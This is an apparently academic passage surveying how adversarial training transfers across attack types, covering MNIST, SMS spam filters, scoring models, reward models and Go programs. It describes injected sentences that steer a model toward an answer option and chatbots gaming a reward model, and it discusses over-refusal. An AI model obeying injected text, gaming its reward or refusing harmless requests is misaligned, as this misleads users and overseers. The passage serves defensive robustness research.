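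Its first layer contained filters that act as thresholds, and networks with such filters tended to be weak against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks that don't use gradients. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. For example, a threshold at 0.5 turns 0.3 back into 0 and 0.7 back into 1, so it cancels any change of up to 0.3, however many pixels the attacker alters. It doesn't stop an attacker who changes a few pixels from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. An $\ell_2$ radius of 2 allows four such changes, and an $\ell_1$ radius of 10 allows ten.

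Thresholds also leave the loss flat around each image, so gradient attacks miss adversarial examples. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested $\ell_\infty$-trained MNIST networks with an $\ell_2$ radius of 4. Under ordinary PGD, accuracy was 92.8% for standard adversarial training and 91.7% for TRADES. Accuracy fell to 0.0% and 3.2%, respectively, under an attack that can leave the flat region because it averages gradients from randomly displaced points.

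A radius of 4 is large enough to make the changes visible. When Li and colleagues halved it to 2, accuracy under their attack was 41.0%. They also alternated $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ adversarial examples in training, but each method became robust mainly to one norm. Standard adversarial training reached 84.2% accuracy against their $\ell_\infty$ attack but 18.3% against their $\ell_2$ attack, while TRADES reached 14.5% against the $\ell_\infty$ attack and 84.2% against the $\ell_2$ attack.

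The failures extended to changes that no norm describes well. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) report that the PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did worse than an undefended one when the digits were rotated by 20 degrees before an attack, when five pixels were flipped at random, and when a constant was added to every pixel. They argue that training on some perturbations tends to make other weaknesses worse, and they prefer a strong penalty on the weights, which doesn't single out one perturbation set. A linear classifier for threes and sevens, trained with this penalty and initialized from average digits, had an FGSM error of 59%, compared with 99% for an earlier classifier that used neither. Its error on clean digits was higher, at 4% compared with 1.6%.

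A threshold acts on every digit, including those outside the training set, so memorisation does not explain the MNIST failures. Training changed the function everywhere, but in a way that suited one perturbation set. Li and colleagues did not see the same collapse on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that its higher dimension makes such a degenerate solution harder to reach. Another likely reason is that colour photographs use the whole range of brightness, so a threshold would destroy information the classifier needs.

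### Spam filters and look-alike letters

Text has no natural equivalent of a ball of small changes, so researchers usually test whether training on some kinds of edits protects against others. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a spam filter based on BERT, a widely used language model. They altered copies of 10% of the training spam with two attacks, one inserting visible letters and the other invisible characters, and added these copies to the training data. They tested the filter on seven other attacks and compared it with a filter trained on all nine. The table gives the share of altered spam that each filter caught. The last column divides the gain from training on two attacks by the gain from training on all nine.

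| Attack tested | No attacks in training | Two other attacks | All nine attacks | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added spaces | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% | 50% |
| Deleted letters | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 94% |
| Reordered text | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% | 66% |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% | 66% |

For the five attacks that edit characters or words visibly, the filter trained on two attacks came within 2.3 points of the filter trained on all nine. For look-alike letters, the gap was 19.8 points. Salman and colleagues conclude that robustness transfers within a family of attacks but only partly to attacks that change how the text is encoded.

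The gaps alone exaggerate this contrast. The untrained filter already caught at least 94% of the visibly edited messages, which left little room for a large gap. A larger share of the gain transferred to look-alike letters than to added spaces. The evaluation set had 300 messages, so 2.3 points is about seven messages.

The filter may also have learned to treat odd characters as a sign of spam, because only spam messages were altered in training. The tests measured only how much altered spam it caught, so a filter that flagged every message with odd characters would do well. The network of Kurakin and colleagues may likewise have learned to recognize the attack, since it classified attacked images better than clean ones. Testing the spam filter on legitimate messages with odd characters would help settle whether it relied on them.

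### Injected sentences and disguised characters

A second study from 2026, Khan and P's *Antares-Smaug*, controlled more carefully for what the training examples contained. They attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. An attacker might, for example, add a sentence to a customer's message that tells the model which option to choose.

They sorted their attacks into families and kept some families out of training. Each model was trained on the same 2,818 ordinary examples plus 761 extra ones, which were unchanged copies for the control and the same examples with attacks added for the other models. The table shows how far attack success fell on two groups of held-out attacks. In the control, the attacks in these groups succeeded on 34.3% and 34.7% of the items.

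| Attacks in the extra examples | New injected sentences | New disguised or invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to choose an option | −30.0 points | −2.2 points |
| The bare name of an option | −29.1 points | −1.0 point |
| Character noise | −4.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Neutral filler text | −15.8 points | −1.8 points |
| All four | −30.0 points | −3.0 points |

Training on one kind of injected sentence protected the model against sentences with different wording, including false claims that a reviewer had confirmed the answer. Further tests suggest that this happened because the sentences all name an answer option, so a model that stops responding to such names resists all of them. In the released model, a sentence that named an option moved the model's answer to that option on 31.9% of items, even when the sentence rejected it, while a command that named no option succeeded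 on only 5.2%. This explanation resembles the changed-features view, in which protection reaches every attack that depends on the same feature.

Training on neutral filler roughly halved the success of injected sentences, even though the filler contains no instruction. The model may have learned to give less weight to text attached to the message, but Khan and P did not test this.

Training on character noise lowered the success rate of that same noise by only 5.8 points, so there was little protection to transfer to other attacks. The damage correlated strongly with the number of extra tokens an edit created. Tokens are the fragments a language model divides its input into, and a strange character can break a familiar word into many unfamiliar tokens. The model then has to recognise the word from pieces it has rarely seen together, and a few hundred examples may be too few to teach it to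 do so.

Training on all four families also helped against a persistent attacker, but much less in relative terms than against a single text. A single held-out text succeeded on 5.3% of items on average after the training, compared with 23.2% for an earlier model without it. An attacker who could pick the best of 34 texts for each item succeeded on 57.9%, compared with 87.0% for the earlier model.

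All the texts in this study are synthetic, each trained model comes from one run, and the same people wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones. The contrast between sentences and characters is large enough that some error would not eliminate it, but the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

### Searching for the worst text

Both studies added a fixed set of altered texts to the training data and did not repeat the attack as the model changed. They therefore did not solve a min-max problem, which may explain some of the poor transfer. The usual inner attack is hard to apply to text because it relies on tiny changes, such as raising a pixel's value slightly, whereas a text attack must replace one token with another. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to change one token in a 20-token passage and about $10^{94}$ possible passages of that length.

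Gradients can narrow the search. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. If $u_i$ is the embedding of the present token and $u_j$ that of a replacement, the change in loss is roughly

$$(u_j-u_i)\cdot\nabla_{u_i}L$$

Attacks such as HotFlip use this estimate to choose promising replacements. But the distance from one embedding to another is usually not small, so the estimate can be wrong and the attack has to test the candidates. Testing them makes a strong attack slow to repeat at every training step.

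Another option is to perturb the embeddings themselves. With $u(x)$ for the embeddings of a text $x$, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,u(x),y)+\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,u(x)+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The alteration $\delta$ is continuous again, so PGD works as it does for images. But the ball does not match real attacks well, because most points in it correspond to no text and an ordinary word substitution may fall outside it. An added sentence changes the number of tokens, so no $\delta$ with the original dimensions can represent it.

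Researchers can also perturb the activations inside the network, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. If $a(x)$ is the output of the early layers, the inner attack searches for the worst $a(x)+\delta$, and training adjusts the network to handle it. Researchers hope that very different texts lead to the same failure through similar activations, in which case training on those activations could block attacks that nobody had thought of. Whether it does depends on which layer is perturbed and on whether the perturbed activations resemble any that real texts produce.

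### Transfer between attacks on scoring models

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares several of these methods on retrievers and rerankers, which score how well a passage answers a search query, and on reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. In the main attacks, the attacker edits a bad text until it outscores a good one. In sentence injection, the attacker instead adds an irrelevant sentence to a good text and succeeds if the score rises.

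For the edits, the table gives the average number of steps the attacker needed, counting failed attacks as 512, so higher is better. For injection, lower is better.

| Training | Reranker: steps with letter and word edits | Reranker: injection success | Reward model: steps with token swaps | Reward model: injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 122 | 21.1% | 94 | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 270 | 23.0% | 176 | 1.79% |
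| Token swaps | 202 | 21.8% | 258 | 2.04% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 168 | 20.1% | 123 | 1.99% |
| Injected sentences | 112 | 0.20% | 142 | 0.03% |
| All four | 273 | 0.32% | 272 | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit helped against the other. Training on perturbed embeddings also helped against edits, though usually less, as we might expect if a word swap moves the embedding in a direction that training covered, but farther than training went. None of these methods did much against injected sentences in rerankers. Training on injected sentences almost eliminated that attack but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Reward models were a partial exception, since injection training also protected them against edits. Tamber and colleagues do not establish why they differed.

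Combining the four methods gave the broadest protection, as training on the union of norms did for images, but it did not make the models secure. With up to 512 steps, token swaps succeeded on 64.7% of attempts against the combined reward model, compared with 95.3% without adversarial training. Token swaps succeeded on every attempt against every trained retriever, although attacks on the combined one took about 24 steps instead of 16.

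Tamber and colleagues also tested the same reward models against an attack that nobody had designed. Developers often train a chatbot to produce replies that a reward model scores highly, and the chatbot may learn to write replies that score highly without being good. They trained chatbots on an ordinary reward model and on adversarially trained ones, then had another language model compare the replies. It chose the chatbot trained on the medium-strength combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 42.6%, with ties in the rest. Under a stronger penalty for departing from the original chatbot, the shares were 46.1% and 39.9%. The improvement is modest but statistically significant. It is valuable evidence of transfer because the chatbot was optimized against the defended reward model itself and was not limited to the edits used to defend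 it.

### The cost of refusing too much

For chatbots, robustness usually means refusing harmful requests however an attacker words them. A chatbot can achieve this by refusing everything, much as the small networks trained by Mądry and colleagues predicted one class for every image. We can therefore interpret a low attack success rate only if we also know how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

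In their review of earlier work, Tamber and colleagues report that training generative models on perturbed embeddings often improved resistance to several families of attack but made the models less useful. They describe a similar loss of usefulness for MixAT, a 2025 method that combines perturbed embeddings with reworded attacks. This loss is different from over-refusal, because a model can become worse at a task without refusing it, or refuse many harmless requests while still doing well on standard tests.

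In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, training spam filters on all nine attacks raised the share of legitimate messages flagged as spam from 0.30% to 0.82%. If 5% of incoming messages are spam, about one in 18 flagged messages is legitimate before the training and about one in seven after it. An increase of half a percentage point can therefore matter a good deal when most inputs are harmless, as they also are for a chatbot that receives few harmful requests.

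### New adversaries in Go

The board game Go removes some of these difficulties because its rules define exactly what an attacker may do and who has won. Earlier work had shown that programs far stronger than any human could lose to simple strategies. The best known is the cyclic attack, in which the attacker leads the program to form a ring-shaped group of stones that the program wrongly evaluates as safe.

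*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeatedly training an attacker and a defender against each other, and changing the type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but new adversaries trained against each program still found ways to win. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack.

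Unlike an $\ell_\infty$-trained network under $\ell_1$ attacks, the Go defenders failed against new strategies from the same set of allowed attacks as the old ones, since every adversary in Go plays legal moves. The defenders had learned to handle particular ways of forming a ring but not to judge such groups correctly in general, and the repeated inner attack had not found enough of the other ways to make them learn this.
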